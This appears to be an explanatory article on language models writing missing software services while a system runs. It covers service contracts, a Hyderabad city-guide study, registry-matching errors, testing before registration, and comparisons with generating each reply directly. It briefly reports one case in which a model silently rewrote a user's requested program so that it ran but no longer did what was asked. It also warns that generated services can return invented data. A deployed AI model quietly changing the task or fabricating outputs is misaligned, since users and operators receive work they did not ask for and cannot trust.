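# Software services written by a language model while the system is running, and how far they can be relied on

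## Services, contracts and what it means for a service to be missing

Most large software systems are collections of smaller programs that call one another over a network. A *service* is a program that others call in this way, through a defined interface, to get data or have something done. Its *caller* is the program that sends the request and depends on the reply. People usually write, test and release a service before any caller uses it. But when some systems need a service that does not exist or has gone offline, they now send a description of it to a large language model (a program trained on text and code that can produce both) and use the resulting code immediately. A service made this way is a *generated service*. How far a caller can rely on it depends on what callers rely on in any service, and on how much of that the model could find out.

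### One service and its contract

Adnan, Miryala and colleagues (2025) built a city guide for Hyderabad in India, which they describe in *Leveraging LLMs for Dynamic IoT Systems Generation through Mixed-Initiative Interaction*. A tourist tells the system that they have three hours to spare, and it assembles a small web application from services such as a restaurant finder, a source of historical information and a crowd monitor. The paper lists the crowd monitor's inputs, a place and a time, but not its output, so the reply below is an illustration of what a guide would need back.

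Request:

```
{ "location": "Charminar",
  "time": "2026-12-05T17:00:00+05:30" }
```

Reply:

```
{ "location": "Charminar",
  "density": 2.4,
  "unit": "people per square metre",
  "measured_at": "2026-12-05T16:58:00+05:30" }
```

The guide reads the density, compares it with a threshold and either sends the tourist to the Charminar, a monument in the old city, or suggests going later. The last two fields, the unit and the time of measurement, matter as much as the number. A reading of 2.4 means the place is crowded if the unit is people per square metre, but almost empty if it is percent of capacity. Without the time, the guide cannot tell a two-minute-old reading from yesterday's.

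A *service contract* is everything a caller may rely on: the form of requests and replies, their meaning, side effects, errors and timing. The form is the easy part to specify for the crowd monitor. For a square with no sensor, the monitor could return an error message or a density of zero, and a guide whose programmer expected an error will treat the zero as an empty square. The monitor might answer a request about tomorrow with a forecast or refuse it, and it may or may not record where the tourist is heading. The guide also stops waiting for a reply after a set time, which someone chose based on the service's usual speed.

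Much of a service's contract is seldom written down. *Web Services Architecture* (2004), a reference document from the web standards body W3C, separates a service's description (message formats, data types and network addresses) from its semantics, the shared expectation about how it behaves. It applies the word "contract" to both, and notes that the agreement about behaviour may be implicit or oral. The OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0* defines a standard machine-readable format for the description, from which a person or a program can learn how to call a service without seeing its source code or watching its traffic. In practice, a file in this format tends to specify the form of messages but omit the rules behind them. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a stand-in for a payment service, built from the specification alone, that approves every well-formed charge,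 whatever the card or the amount.

W3C also distinguishes a service, which is a set of functions, from the program that carries them out. An owner can replace the program with one written in a different language, and the service remains the same. The idea of a generated replacement depends on this distinction. By that reasoning, a crowd monitor that a model wrote a minute ago can provide the same service as the one it replaces, provided it meets the whole contract, including the unwritten parts.

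A running system finds its services through a *registry*, a list of the services with their descriptions and parameters. In the Hyderabad guide, the entry for the crowd monitor gives a name, the parameters location and time, and the description "Tracks and reports real-time crowd density at various locations". It gives no unit and no rule for squares without sensors, though Adnan and colleagues say an entry may also carry data schemas and addresses. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for homes, laboratories and factories in which programs exchange messages on named channels. For each channel, the registry holds the sender, the receivers and a captured sample of a real message, so a model that writes a new receiver gets the actual field names instead of guessing them. A captured reply from the crowd monitor would show the unit, but it would not show what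 happens when a sensor fails unless one had failed at the moment of capture.

In practice, a service counts as missing when no entry in the registry matches the need. The Hyderabad guide looks for an entry whose description matches the need in meaning and whose parameters cover it, and if it finds none, it has a new service written. A system with a fixed tool catalogue, a set of services that people chose and checked before release, would have to go without the service. Because the guide relies on descriptions, it will have a needless duplicate written if a good crowd monitor is badly described. It can also overlook a real gap when an existing entry is vaguely similar to what is needed.

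### Never built, offline or changed

A service can be missing because nobody built it, because it exists but does not respond, or because its interface has changed and its callers still use the old one. The effect on the guide is much the same in each case, since it gets no usable density. The cases differ greatly for the model that has to write the remedy, because each leaves different evidence.

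When nobody has built the service, the model has to work from a request, such as one for the current crowd density at historical sites. Such requests do arise after release. When 15 students tried the Hyderabad guide, crowd monitoring was the addition they asked for most, with seven mentions. Besides the request, the model has only the surrounding system to draw on, chiefly the descriptions of other services and the layout of the databases. Adnan and colleagues allow generation only where suitable sensor data already exist. This limit is sensible because a model can write code that reads a sensor but cannot supply the readings.

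Even with the data in place, a wish leaves much unspecified. *A-JIT* (Marron and Barr, 2026), a proposal for software that writes its own missing parts, gives the example of a function that converts a weather forecast from American to metric units, where the metric version may leave out the precipitation field. The function could convert zero inches of rain to zero millimetres or to no value at all, and both fit the declared types. Only someone who knows what other programs do with the field can choose, and *A-JIT* lets the developer attach the choice to the gap as a formal condition. The crowd monitor has a similar problem, since "density" might mean the average over the whole square or the figure for its fullest corner. Nobody can check its answer against an *original service*, meaning a human-written program that does the same job, because there isn't one.

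An offline service leaves more behind. Its callers still exist, and their code shows which fields they read. The registry still lists the service, and the operator may have its source code or recordings of past traffic. In their user study, Adnan and colleagues deliberately kept three services offline during each session and replaced them with generated ones without telling the participants.

Recorded traffic is hard to use because a reply can depend on state that the request doesn't show, and because recordings contain mostly ordinary cases. *Mining Service Behavior for Stateful Service Emulation* (Hossain, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first problem from a staff directory's log. A request to delete the entry for Judith gets the reply "Not Found". Later, another request adds Judith, and then the same deletion succeeds. The result depends on the order of events, so a generator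 that looks at one pair of request and reply at a time will miss the rule. The crowd monitor's replies depend on the current crowd in the street, so a program that repeats recorded replies will report an earlier crowd. The second problem appears in one of Zhang's test systems, where a payment service declines any charge above $100. The recordings contain no declined charge, so a replay approves $100.01.

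That limit would be easy to see in the source code. In results from April 2026, Zhang found that Claude Sonnet, standing in for unavailable services, reproduced the values callers look at in 93 percent of scenarios when it had the source code and in 18 percent when it did not.

An offline service also differs from other missing services because it may come back. Kasnesis and colleagues built their system to keep restarting a failed program at growing intervals, up to an hour, because they reasoned that most outages end by themselves. For a short outage, waiting may be better than writing a replacement. The fault may also be one that new code cannot fix. If the crowd monitor is silent because the sensors have lost power, a rewritten monitor will receive no data either.

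When a service's interface changes, the service still runs, but callers written for the old version can no longer use it. The generator then has both the old and the new contract, and only has to write an adapter that translates between them. *SAGAI-MID* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes such a change in a weather service. A client still sends the old form, a flat list with the city, temperature, humidity, wind speed and time. The new version requires the city inside a location group and the three readings inside a measurements group. The field "temperature_celsius" has become "temp_f", so a reading of 18.5 has to arrive as 65.3, and "wind_speed_kmh" has become "wind_mph", which turns 15.3 into 9.51. The time was a written-out date and is now a count of seconds since the start of 1970. A program first compares the structure of the two formal descriptions. A language model then looks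 for differences in naming and units and writes a short Python function to convert the data. The system tries the function on a sample, stores it and uses it for later requests without calling the model again.

Two contracts are the best of the three kinds of evidence, but they mostly describe the form of the data. Larsen and Moghaddam tested six model configurations, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on ten conversions of this kind. All six matched the fields almost perfectly, with an overlap score of at least 0.98 out of 1. The errors were in the values. On the two hardest tasks, one of which required a change of units, the full answer was right only 50 to 56 percent of the time.

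The field names in the weather example at least include the units. Suppose the people who run the crowd monitor switch from people per square metre to percentage of safe capacity, but keep "density" as a number and "unit" as text. The formal descriptions before and after the change are then identical, so comparing them reveals nothing to adapt. Even a model that detected the change would need the area and permitted capacity of every square to convert the values. The literature review *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) reports the same limit in work on web services, where comparing OpenAPI files can automatically produce a migration guide, but a person still has to deal with changes of meaning.

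### From the gap to a running service

The system goes through much the same loop for every kind of missing service. It detects the gap when the registry has no match or a call fails, then describes the need in a prompt that combines the request with any available evidence. The model generates the code, and the system checks it, registers it and calls it to answer the request. Systems differ greatly in how much they check. The Hyderabad guide adds a new service to its registry straight after generation, and Adnan and colleagues leave functional testing to future work, while Kasnesis and colleagues screen the code for forbidden operations before it runs. The loop is a special case of an older design in which software monitors itself, analyses its situation, plans a change and carries it out, typically with no human involved. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) survey such software in *Generative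 AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*.

That last feature separates the practice from the far more common use of language models by programmers. A developer with a coding assistant may accept code that a model wrote in seconds, but a person decides whether and when it goes into service. *Adopting Large Language Models to Automated System Integration* (Pesl, 2025) explicitly relies on that person. In Pesl's experiments, only models of the time with more than 70 billion parameters solved any of the tasks perfectly. Pesl still counts the near misses as useful because an engineer can finish them with little effort. When a caller is already waiting for a reply, a near miss is a fault because no engineer can finish the code first.

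The system of Kasnesis and colleagues falls in between. A person confirms the plan for a new program, and an operator must approve any software package that is not on a list of permitted ones, but neither step requires reading the code. In their demonstration, the user tested the repair mechanism by asking for a counter that would divide by zero on reaching ten. The counter failed, and the model rewrote it without the division. The new version kept running, as intended, but no longer did what the user had asked for. Kasnesis and colleagues leave it to the operator to judge such cases afterwards.

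### Two ancestors

For more than two decades, researchers in *automated service composition* have tried to build systems that take a user's request, find suitable services on a network, and select, arrange and run them without supervision. *Initial Steps in Integrating Large Reasoning and Action Models for Service Composition* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2025) divides the process into six phases: specifying the request, discovering services, composing them, executing the result, monitoring it, and adapting it, for instance by replacing a service that has failed. It places most established techniques at about level 2 on a scale from 0 (all by hand) to 5 (fully automatic). The classical methods used planning algorithms to work out a sequence of calls from formal models of each service. According to Pesl, they always produced correct results, but somebody had to write all the models by hand, and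 few organisations ever used them. Composition also works only with existing services, so it can connect a crowd monitor to a route planner only if someone has already built both.

Afshari, Barr and Su (2012), in *Liberating the Programmer with Prorogued Programming*, extended the C# language so that a programmer could mark a call to a function that did not exist yet and run the program anyway. When the program reached the call, it displayed the arguments and prompted the programmer for the value to return. It saved the answer and reused it whenever the same arguments came up. In their example, a programmer tries out an email reader before writing the code that extracts the sender and the subject, typing these in by hand the first time. The saved pairs of arguments and answers could later serve as tests for the real function. Afshari and colleagues concede that someone must usually still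 write that function.

Saved answers suit a function that always gives the same result for the same input. They do not suit a crowd monitor asked about the Charminar "now", because somebody would have to watch the square and type in the current answer. In 2012, a programmer supplied the missing values, which was slow, but the programmer knew what the right answer was supposed to be. Barr returned to the idea 14 years later with Marron, and they identify the labour of making up values by hand as a major barrier to its adoption. In their design, a language model supplies the missing value, or writes the function once enough examples have accumulated. They present the design as a vision and report no measurements.

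## How a running system writes a service it lacks

Adnan and colleagues, by contrast, measured their Hyderabad city guide in a February 2025 paper. The guide runs on simulated data for 12 sensors.

### From a conversation to a list of needs

In the paper's example, a tourist begins with "I have 3 hours to explore Hyderabad's old charm". A language model then leads a dialogue in three passes, each with its own prompts. The first pass collects the weather, the time of day, traffic, air quality, the tourist's location, and any past activities and stated preferences. The model also receives the name, description and parameters of every service in the registry. It records a three-hour limit and an interest in history from the tourist's opening sentence.

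In the second pass the model guesses the tourist's goal and tests its guesses by suggesting activities and asking about whatever is still unclear. Here it chooses the service for historical information. In the third pass it proposes a set of services for the tourist to confirm. The tourist also asks for somewhere to eat, so the model adds the restaurant finder, with Laad Bazaar as the location, any cuisine, and non-vegetarian food. If the tourist rejects the proposal, the dialogue returns to the first pass.

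The outcome is a list of needs, each with a description and values for its parameters. If the tourist also asks how crowded the historical sites are, the list includes a crowd monitor, with a historical site as its location and "now" as its time.

### The generation algorithm

The guide looks up each need in the registry by description and parameters. If nothing matches, it passes the need to a generating component, which works as follows:

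1. It reads the list of registered services.
2. A language model checks again whether one of them satisfies the need. If so, the component returns that service and stops.
3. Otherwise, it fetches the schemas of the databases, which describe their tables and fields.
4. A model picks out the schemas relevant to the need and writes a coding prompt that includes them and says where the data are.
5. A model with coding ability writes the service from that prompt, and the component deploys it.
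6. The component adds the new service to the registry, updates its record of the system's state and returns the service.

For the crowd monitor, step 2 compares the need with entries such as the restaurant finder and finds no match. Step 4 selects the crowd sensors' table and leaves out the restaurants. Step 5 produces a function that takes a location and a time, queries the table and returns a density. Step 6 gives the function an entry with a name, a description and its two parameters. When the next tourist asks about crowds, the lookup finds that entry, and the guide uses the generated monitor like any human-written service.

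A final component, the builder, assembles the page. It chooses a display based on the data type of each reply: one for single numbers, one for lists, one for records with named fields, and plain text for everything else. It places the results in a template, and the tourist gets a link to the finished page. The builder shows a density of 2.4 as a single figure, and it would show a wrong density the same way because it checks only the data type.

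None of the six steps runs the new code to see whether it works, or checks that a matched service responds. A crowd monitor that had stopped responding would therefore still count as a match unless something had removed its entry from the registry.

According to the paper's text, suitable sensor data must already exist, but the algorithm has no branch that enforces this rule. It continues from step 3 to steps 4 and 5 whether or not it has found a relevant schema. If a tourist asks for free parking spaces and no sensor counts cars, the model that prepares the prompt has to detect that the data is missing. If it doesn't, the next model may write a parking service that returns invented numbers, and the builder will display them.

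A later system checks feasibility in a separate step. In *User-Guided Evolution*, Dong, Tinnes and colleagues (2026) modified the email program Mailspring so that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 rewrites parts of its code at a user's request. Before coding starts, a model with read-only access to the code decides whether the request can be met by changing only the parts of the program that are open to change. It rejected 10 of 23 real requests from the program's user forum, 8 of them because they required changes to the protected component that synchronises mail. The rejected requests included the most popular one, an option to stop grouping messages into conversations. Changing only the display would have made the messages look separate, but archiving and labelling would still have applied to whole conversations.

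### Generation times and success rates

Adnan and colleagues measured generation by having three models write each of the guide's nine services three times. In a separate run, they generated each service ten times but did not say which model they used. The table gives averages per service. Tokens are the word fragments that models process.

| Model | Generation succeeded | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
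| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 25.66 s | 2,063 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 100% | 42.40 s | 4,376 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 37% | 7.67 s | 3,482 |
| Separate run, model not named | not given | 15.53 s | 4,993 |

Nobody tested what the services did, so success means only that the model delivered something the guide could take in. After 27 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate for delivery could still be about one in ten. CodeQwen, a small model, failed because it followed instructions inconsistently and made errors in JSON, a standard text format for structured data.

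A model can deliver code much more often than it delivers correct code. In *Dynamic Code Orchestration* (2024), Del Vecchio, Perrault and Furmanek asked ChatGPT 3.5 for 1,640 short functions that solve programming exercises. They could not reliably separate the code from the surrounding text in about 15 percent of the replies. Of the remaining 1,400 functions, 61 percent compiled and ran correctly. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a 100 percent delivery rate still does not show what share of the code is correct.

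The two timing runs are hard to reconcile. The separate run was about ten seconds faster than GPT-4o-mini in the first run, yet it used more than twice as many tokens, and its figures match none of the three models. The runs are safer to read as two measurements under different conditions than as a range for one system. Adnan and colleagues also report a variation of 3.61 percent in the separate run as a sign of consistency. That figure is the spread of the token counts divided by their mean, so it shows that all nine services took about the same number of tokens to write. It doesn't measure whether ten versions of the crowd monitor would give the same density.

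The rest of the process, from the first question to the finished page, takes 23.10 seconds on average, including 18.25 for the dialogue. Adnan and colleagues add the 15.53 seconds from the separate run to get 38.63 seconds for an application with one new service. With GPT-4o-mini's time from the first run, the total would be nearly 49 seconds. A tourist planning an afternoon can wait that long, but a program that times out after five seconds will not get a reply to its first request, even if the generated service is perfect.

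### When the system is wrong about what it lacks

A language model also judges whether the service is missing, and it can be wrong before any code exists. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) lists service matching and the generation of digital resources as separate roles for a model. The distinction is useful because a system can write excellent code and still duplicate a service it already has.

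Adnan and colleagues tested the first part of the judgement, working out which services a request needs. In 100 simulated conversations, one program played a tourist with one of 25 set goals and another played the guide. Each goal came with a list of required services. A visit to Ramoji Film City, for instance, required ticket sales and travel options. If the guide proposes both, plus the restaurant finder and the crowd monitor, its precision is 0.5, because two of its four proposals are on the list, and its recall is 1, because it included every required service.

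With GPT-4o-mini, the guide had an overall precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.78, so nearly half of the services it proposed were not on the list, and it left out more than a fifth of those that were. The parameter values, such as the exact site or cuisine, were right only 69 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V2.5 had slightly better precision and recall, at 0.55 and 0.82, and CodeQwen had much worse, at 0.28 and 0.67.

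The precision figure is probably too harsh. A crowd monitor could be useful on a trip to a film studio even if the list omits it, and Adnan and colleagues concede that their measure gives no credit for helpful extras. But unneeded extras do have drawbacks in a system that generates services. One that is already in the registry only clutters the page, but if it isn't there, the guide takes half a minute to write it and then keeps it. If the dialogue misses a needed service, the guide never looks it up in the registry, so it neither finds it nor writes it.

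The simulation did not measure how often the lookup itself goes wrong. The lookup can go wrong in two ways, and the registry's entries are enough to construct an example of each.

The first is a false absence, in which the lookup misses a service that already exists. Suppose the crowd monitor is in the registry with the parameters location and time, and a tourist asks for a quiet hour at the Charminar. The dialogue turns this into a need for a "busyness" service with the parameters site_name and time. The descriptions mean much the same, but a literal comparison fails because the monitor has no parameter called site_name. This mismatch can easily happen, since the registry itself uses site_name for historical information and location for restaurants. The model in step 2 may detect the mistake. If it doesn't, the guide writes a second crowd monitor, which might well report percent of capacity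 instead of people per square metre. The next tourist's page could then show 2.4 or 60 for the same square, depending on which monitor the lookup returns.

The second is a false match. On Friday, a tourist asks how crowded the Charminar will be on Saturday at five. The need is for crowd density at a location and time, which fits the monitor's parameters exactly, and the monitor's description differs only in the words "real-time". The guide accepts the match and calls the monitor. If the monitor returns its latest reading, the page presents Friday's crowd density as a forecast for Saturday. The parameter rule does little to prevent this, because it only checks that the existing service accepts every parameter in the need. A need with location as its only parameter would even pass this check against the restaurant finder, which takes a location, a cuisine and a diet, so only the comparison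 of descriptions could reject the match.

A false match is more dangerous than a false absence because it is harder to notice. It produces no new code, no new entry and usually no error message, whereas a false absence wastes time but leaves a duplicate that somebody can find later.

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, took tasks that three strong models had solved, removed the tools that all the successful runs had used, and told nine models to stop if a task had become impossible. Two annotators checked a sample of the altered tasks and found that about 95 percent were impossible. GPT-5.5 carried on in 23.5 percent of cases, and the worst model, Qwen3.5-9B, in 73.9 percent. If a model carries on in a system like the city guide, the system gets no request for the missing service.

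The rate of overlooked gaps fell sharply when one model planned the task before another carried it out, to 2.6 percent for the best pair. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the capabilities it needs, which exposes a gap early. But their measure counts only overlooked gaps, so a planner that declared every tool missing would score a perfect zero, even though it would cause a system that generates services on demand to duplicate services it already has.

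Models also chose too many tools in *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, a 2026 study of models that act in a physical or simulated world. The stronger models included nearly all the tools that a task required (recall of 0.97 to 0.99), but also some that it didn't (precision of 0.81 to 0.93). The tasks differ too much from the Hyderabad simulation for a direct comparison, but the models in both added unneeded tools more often than they left out needed ones.

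### Keeping duplicates out of the registry

Duplicates make every later lookup use more tokens, because the model in step 2 reads the whole list of services. Adnan and colleagues found that token use rose as the number of services grew. Several systems from 2026 therefore compare a new tool with the existing ones before they keep it.

*ToolSmith* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generates tools for models that answer questions about images by searching the web. It works from a collection of failed attempts, so no user is waiting. A model first decides whether a new tool would have helped or whether the attempt failed for another reason, such as wrong arguments to an existing tool or poor search results. For this decision, the model is given the correct answer, which a live system does not have.

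A program then compares the text of the gap with the description of every existing tool. It scores the words they share, giving rare words more weight, and skips the gap if the similarity exceeds 0.40. After generation, it compares the new tool's description in the same way, with a limit of 0.55. In one run with GPT-5 on 300 questions, the system found 73 apparent gaps and skipped 23 of them as near-duplicates. Sun and colleagues consider shared words sufficient for catching obvious overlaps, but this method would miss the second crowd monitor if one description used "busyness" and the other "crowd density".

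*CoCoDA* (2026) sets a stricter test, instructing a model to merge two tools only if their inputs and outputs are compatible, their specifications are logically equivalent, and their recorded examples agree wherever the inputs overlap. The two crowd monitors would fail the last condition, since one returns 2.4 where the other returns 60. Both would therefore stay in the library. That is right in that no caller could safely swap one for the other, but the registry would still hold two services for one need. *El Agente Forjador* (2026), a system for quantum chemistry, instead merges overlapping tools afterwards. In a demonstration, this reduced the number of tools from 18 to 15, after a separate model had checked the merged versions.

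Comparing descriptions would not have prevented one duplicate in the Mailspring study. A user had asked for a button to check for new mail, and the maintainers had declined because the program already receives mail as soon as it arrives. GPT-6.1 did not have the maintainers' explanation and built the button. According to Dong and colleagues, the button worked perfectly and had no visible effect.

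A duplicate matters more the longer it stays available. *CUAWright* (2026) gives a model a private workspace where it can write its own tools while operating a computer. In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model saved at least one tool in 84.8 percent of tasks. It wrote 776 files and ran only about a quarter of them more than once. Redundant code of this kind takes a little time to write and then goes unused, but a duplicate in the city guide's registry remains available to every later lookup.

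### Similar code can behave differently

Adnan and colleagues judged the quality of the generated code by comparing it with the original services, using the measure from *CodeBERTScore* (2023). A neural network turns each token of both programs into a list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings. The measure then matches each token with the most similar one in the other program and averages the similarities. Precision is the average over the generated code, recall is the average over the original, and the F1 score combines the two. DeepSeek-V2.5 reached a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.88, and GPT-4o-mini scored about the same.

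Adnan and colleagues interpret precision as correctness and recall as completeness. The scores cannot support that reading, because the measure never runs the code. Here are two possible versions of the crowd monitor:

```python
def crowd_monitor(location, time):
    rows = readings(location, until=time)
    latest = max(rows, key=lambda r: r["measured_at"])
    return latest["people"] / latest["area_m2"]
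```

```python
def crowd_monitor(location, time):
    rows = readings(location, until=time)
    latest = min(rows, key=lambda r: r["measured_at"])
    return latest["people"] / latest["area_m2"]
```

The two versions differ by one word in the third line. The first picks the most recent reading and the second picks the oldest. Suppose a square of 400 square metres held 120 people at 6 a.m. and 960 at 4:58 p.m. At 5 p.m., the first version returns 2.4 people per square metre and the second returns 0.3. Both run without errors, and the builder displays their results in the same way. A score that averages over all the tokens will rate the two versions as almost identical. It can also give a low rating to a version that works correctly, since one that leaves the sorting to the database might share few tokens with the first and still return 2.4.

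*CodeBERTScore* validated the measure partly by showing that it separates programs that solve the same competition problem from randomly paired ones, which is much easier than telling max from min in otherwise identical code. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) tested directly whether the score tracks correctness, found only a weak correlation and concluded that the score is not a reliable proxy. An F1 of 0.88 shows that the models wrote code resembling the originals, but it is unknown how many of the nine services gave right answers. Adnan and colleagues accept that the score may miss differences in meaning and propose that future versions use a language model to test each service before the guide integrates it.

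### Testing before registration

Systems published in the autumn of 2026 test the services they generate. *ReqEvolve* (Fahim and Ferrari, 2026) extends Python programs at a user's request, using a test loop from *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (2026). In its example, a member of a social network writes "I want to discover people to connect with". GPT-4.1 compares the request with the registered functions and calls one immediately if it fits. Otherwise, the system guesses the missing details, for instance that the user wants to expand their circle of friends. It turns the result into conditions, such as returning an empty list for a user with no connections, and writes tests from them. Then it writes the function, runs the tests, and runs a second set aimed at the finished code. It tries up to six times and adds the function to the registry only if the code passes. Permanently adding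 a generated service after it has passed checks is called *promotion*.

In 257 of 288 runs, the result met all the criteria that Fahim and Ferrari had set in advance. A second model judged this by reading the code, and a human reviewer agreed with it in 83 percent of the sampled cases. Fahim and Ferrari did not evaluate the system's decision to generate a new function. Their system looks for an existing function before it has clarified the request, whereas the city guide does so after its three-pass dialogue. They acknowledge that the early search may miss functions that the clarified request would have matched. The generated code also failed to reuse existing code in 14 of the 31 failed runs, where it did not use either the project's classes or functions that the system had generated earlier.

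The results of Mailspring's checks suggest how many errors a system like the city guide might let through. Before activating a change, Mailspring checks its data types, applies style and security rules, runs the full test suite and sends any errors back to the model for repair. Of the 12 changes that went live, 11 needed at least one repair, although GPT-6.1 is far newer than any model in the Hyderabad study. The city guide has no such checks, so it would have registered the first drafts. The checks also take time. The median change to Mailspring took seven minutes from request to activation, compared with less than a minute for a new page in Hyderabad.

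Fahim and Ferrari also limit who depends on new code. In their design, only the person who asked for a generated function can use it at first. Other users get access after a developer has inspected the code and the logs.

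## Generating each reply or generating the code

In Fahim and Ferrari's system, GPT-4.1 writes a function that runs without the model after passing its tests. A system can instead send every request to a model, which writes the reply itself. For the crowd monitor, the prompt would contain the request, the service contract and the latest readings, say 960 people on 400 square metres, and the model would return a density of 2.4 in the agreed format. The next tourist's request would need another call to the model. If the model instead writes a function that divides people by area, the computer runs that function for every later request.

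### Delay and cost

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the company XY.AI Labs, compared the two approaches using Claude Opus 4.5 on 400 tasks from a public benchmark. Each task requires turning a question in ordinary language into a call to the right function with the right parameters. When the model answered every request itself, the median reply took 2,004 milliseconds. Code that the model had written in advance took 4.5 milliseconds.

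The model used 552 tokens for each direct answer. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens once and none afterwards, so direct answers had used more tokens in total after about 17 requests, and 57 times as many after 1,000. The services in the Hyderabad guide took roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens each to write. At 552 tokens per reply, direct answers would use more than that within ten requests, though testing and repairing the services would raise that number. If one tourist calls a service only once, writing it takes more tokens than answering directly.

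The first caller is better off with a generated reply, which takes two seconds. A program that times out after five seconds would receive that reply, but it would time out before the Hyderabad guide had written a service.

Two hobby projects ran whole applications without any code on the server. *Why write code if the LLM can just do the thing?* (samrolken, November 2025) describes a contact manager in which a model with access to a database handled every web request. It worked, but each request took 30 to 60 seconds and cost about five cents. *The model IS the backend* (Friend, 2026) describes a score tracker for ultimate frisbee built on Anthropic's Claude. Friend cut the delay from about 50 seconds to between 5 and 10, partly by switching to a smaller model and asking it to return only what had changed.

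Friend gained flexibility in exchange for the delay. A teammate had spent two years adding special cases to an ordinary program for the same job, but it still could not handle late arrivals and injuries. With the model, a player could explain the situation aloud. But the model often broke the simple rules for rotating players. In one demonstration it put eight people on the field, one too many, and at one point it listed the same player twice.

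### Repeatability

A program that divides 960 by 400 gets 2.4 every time, but a model may give different answers even if the operator fixes every setting that controls randomness. *CoRun* (2026) traces the variation to the way servers process requests from many users together. The size of the group changes with the traffic, which slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic, and a tiny difference early in a reply can grow into a different answer. Operators can prevent this, but according to *BlockLock* (2026) every existing remedy has a drawback, and one that it tested took more than three times as long as ordinary processing.

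In the comparison by Trooskens and colleagues, direct answers were reproducible 95 percent of the time, while the code's answers were always reproducible. Varied wording in an error message may not matter to a caller, but a guide that compares the density with a threshold could send one tourist to the Charminar and turn the next one away on the same reading.

Generated code also repeats its mistakes consistently. Of the 400 programs that Claude wrote, 16 gave wrong results. All 16 had valid syntax and ran without errors, and only comparing their results with known correct answers revealed the mistakes. A system that writes a missing service rarely has such answers, so it would have put the 16 programs into use.

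### Something to inspect

If the crowd monitor runs on generated code and returns 0.3 for a packed square, an operator can open the code and find that it picks the oldest reading instead of the newest. If the model generates each reply, the operator has only a log of prompts and answers. They can change the prompt, but they cannot identify the step that went wrong or be sure that the change fixed it. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason for having a model write rules for assessing company founders as Python functions. A person can read a rule that gives an odd result, edit it and run it again. The functions also need no further calls to the model, whether they assess 1,000 founders or 100,000.

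*Harness as a Language* (2026) describes an arrangement between these two. It adds a function called "invoke" to a programming language, and a model writes a new body for that function each time the program calls it. People can read the code each call leaves behind, but they can't be certain from it what the next call will do, because that call will run different code.

Some jobs do not reduce to code that a person could usefully inspect. Trooskens and colleagues also had their systems extract data from 5,680 scanned invoices in many layouts. Fixed text patterns got 20.3 percent of the key fields right, and Claude, reading each invoice, got 80.0 percent. A combined version used generated code to control the steps and called the model only to read the fields. It matched Claude on the key fields, did better on the itemised lines (80.4 percent against 74.5), and took less than half the median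 time. A service that sorts visitors' complaints by subject probably needs a model at run time, unlike a crowd monitor that reads numbers from sensors. If it does, its replies can vary even though it runs on generated code.

### Memory of earlier requests

Many services have to remember earlier requests. If a caller reserves a ticket and then confirms the reservation, the second reply depends on the first request. Generated code can write the reservation to a database. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), for example, a model uses a description of each tool and a pool of recorded calls to write Python stand-ins for personal applications. A generated module loads and saves the data between calls.

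A model that composes each reply has no record of earlier requests except what its prompt contains. Friend sent the complete state of the game with every request. Zhang's MIRAGE system, which replaces unavailable services during testing, keeps the last 20 exchanges in the prompt. A reservation made 25 exchanges ago is no longer in the prompt, and the model may reply that it doesn't exist.

Even when a model is given the full state, it often fails to update it correctly. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 calls to simulated tools. Each model received the tool's source code and all the stored data, and had to produce both the reply and the resulting changes to the data. On calls that changed the data, the best model got the data exactly right 23 percent of the time, or 25 percent with extended reasoning. Five of the seven models still got the reply right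 on 64 to 82 percent of these calls.

One of the calls checks a one-time password and changes five fields. Six models worded the reply correctly, but none got all five changes right. Every model missed the time of the check, which the real tool takes from the clock. Qwen3.5 came closest, with all five fields present and a time 34 seconds off. Marking that as a failure is harsh, since no model can work out the clock time from source code. But such values appeared in only about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes. Other errors contradicted the code in the prompt. For example, three models rejected valid wildlife sightings for an "invalid latitude" such as 38.75, although the tool contains no such check.

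The caller cannot detect this kind of error when it happens, because it still receives "reservation confirmed". The error becomes apparent only when a later request looks for the missing record.

Splitting the work between a model and ordinary code can reduce computation with little loss of accuracy. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) simulated websites on which other models could practise. When a model worked out every step, the simulation matched the reference 97.1 percent of the time and needed 17.8 model calls per session. In a second version, code handled scrolling and navigation, and the model only proposed lasting changes, such as placing an order. A program rejected any change that broke the site's rules. This version matched the reference 96.3 percent of the time and used 83 percent fewer tokens. Without the check on proposed changes, the match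 fell to 88.2 percent.

### MIRAGE: how closely generated replies match a real service

Developers often have to test a program without the services it calls, because those services are expensive to run or belong to another team. MIRAGE replaces such a service, called a dependency, during tests and never serves real users. It receives each request, passes it to Claude Sonnet and returns the model's answer as a status code and a body in JSON. The fullest version of the prompt contains the dependency's source code, the caller's source code and a summary of recorded traffic.

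Zhang tested it on 14 caller-dependency pairs from three systems. Two are public demonstration shops, Google's Online Boutique and Weaveworks' Sock Shop. The third is a set of order, stock, payment and shipping services that Zhang wrote and had not published, so no model could have learned them in training. Zhang designed 110 scenarios, each a short sequence of requests, and concentrated on errors and boundary cases. The real service and its replacement received the same requests, and a program compared their replies.

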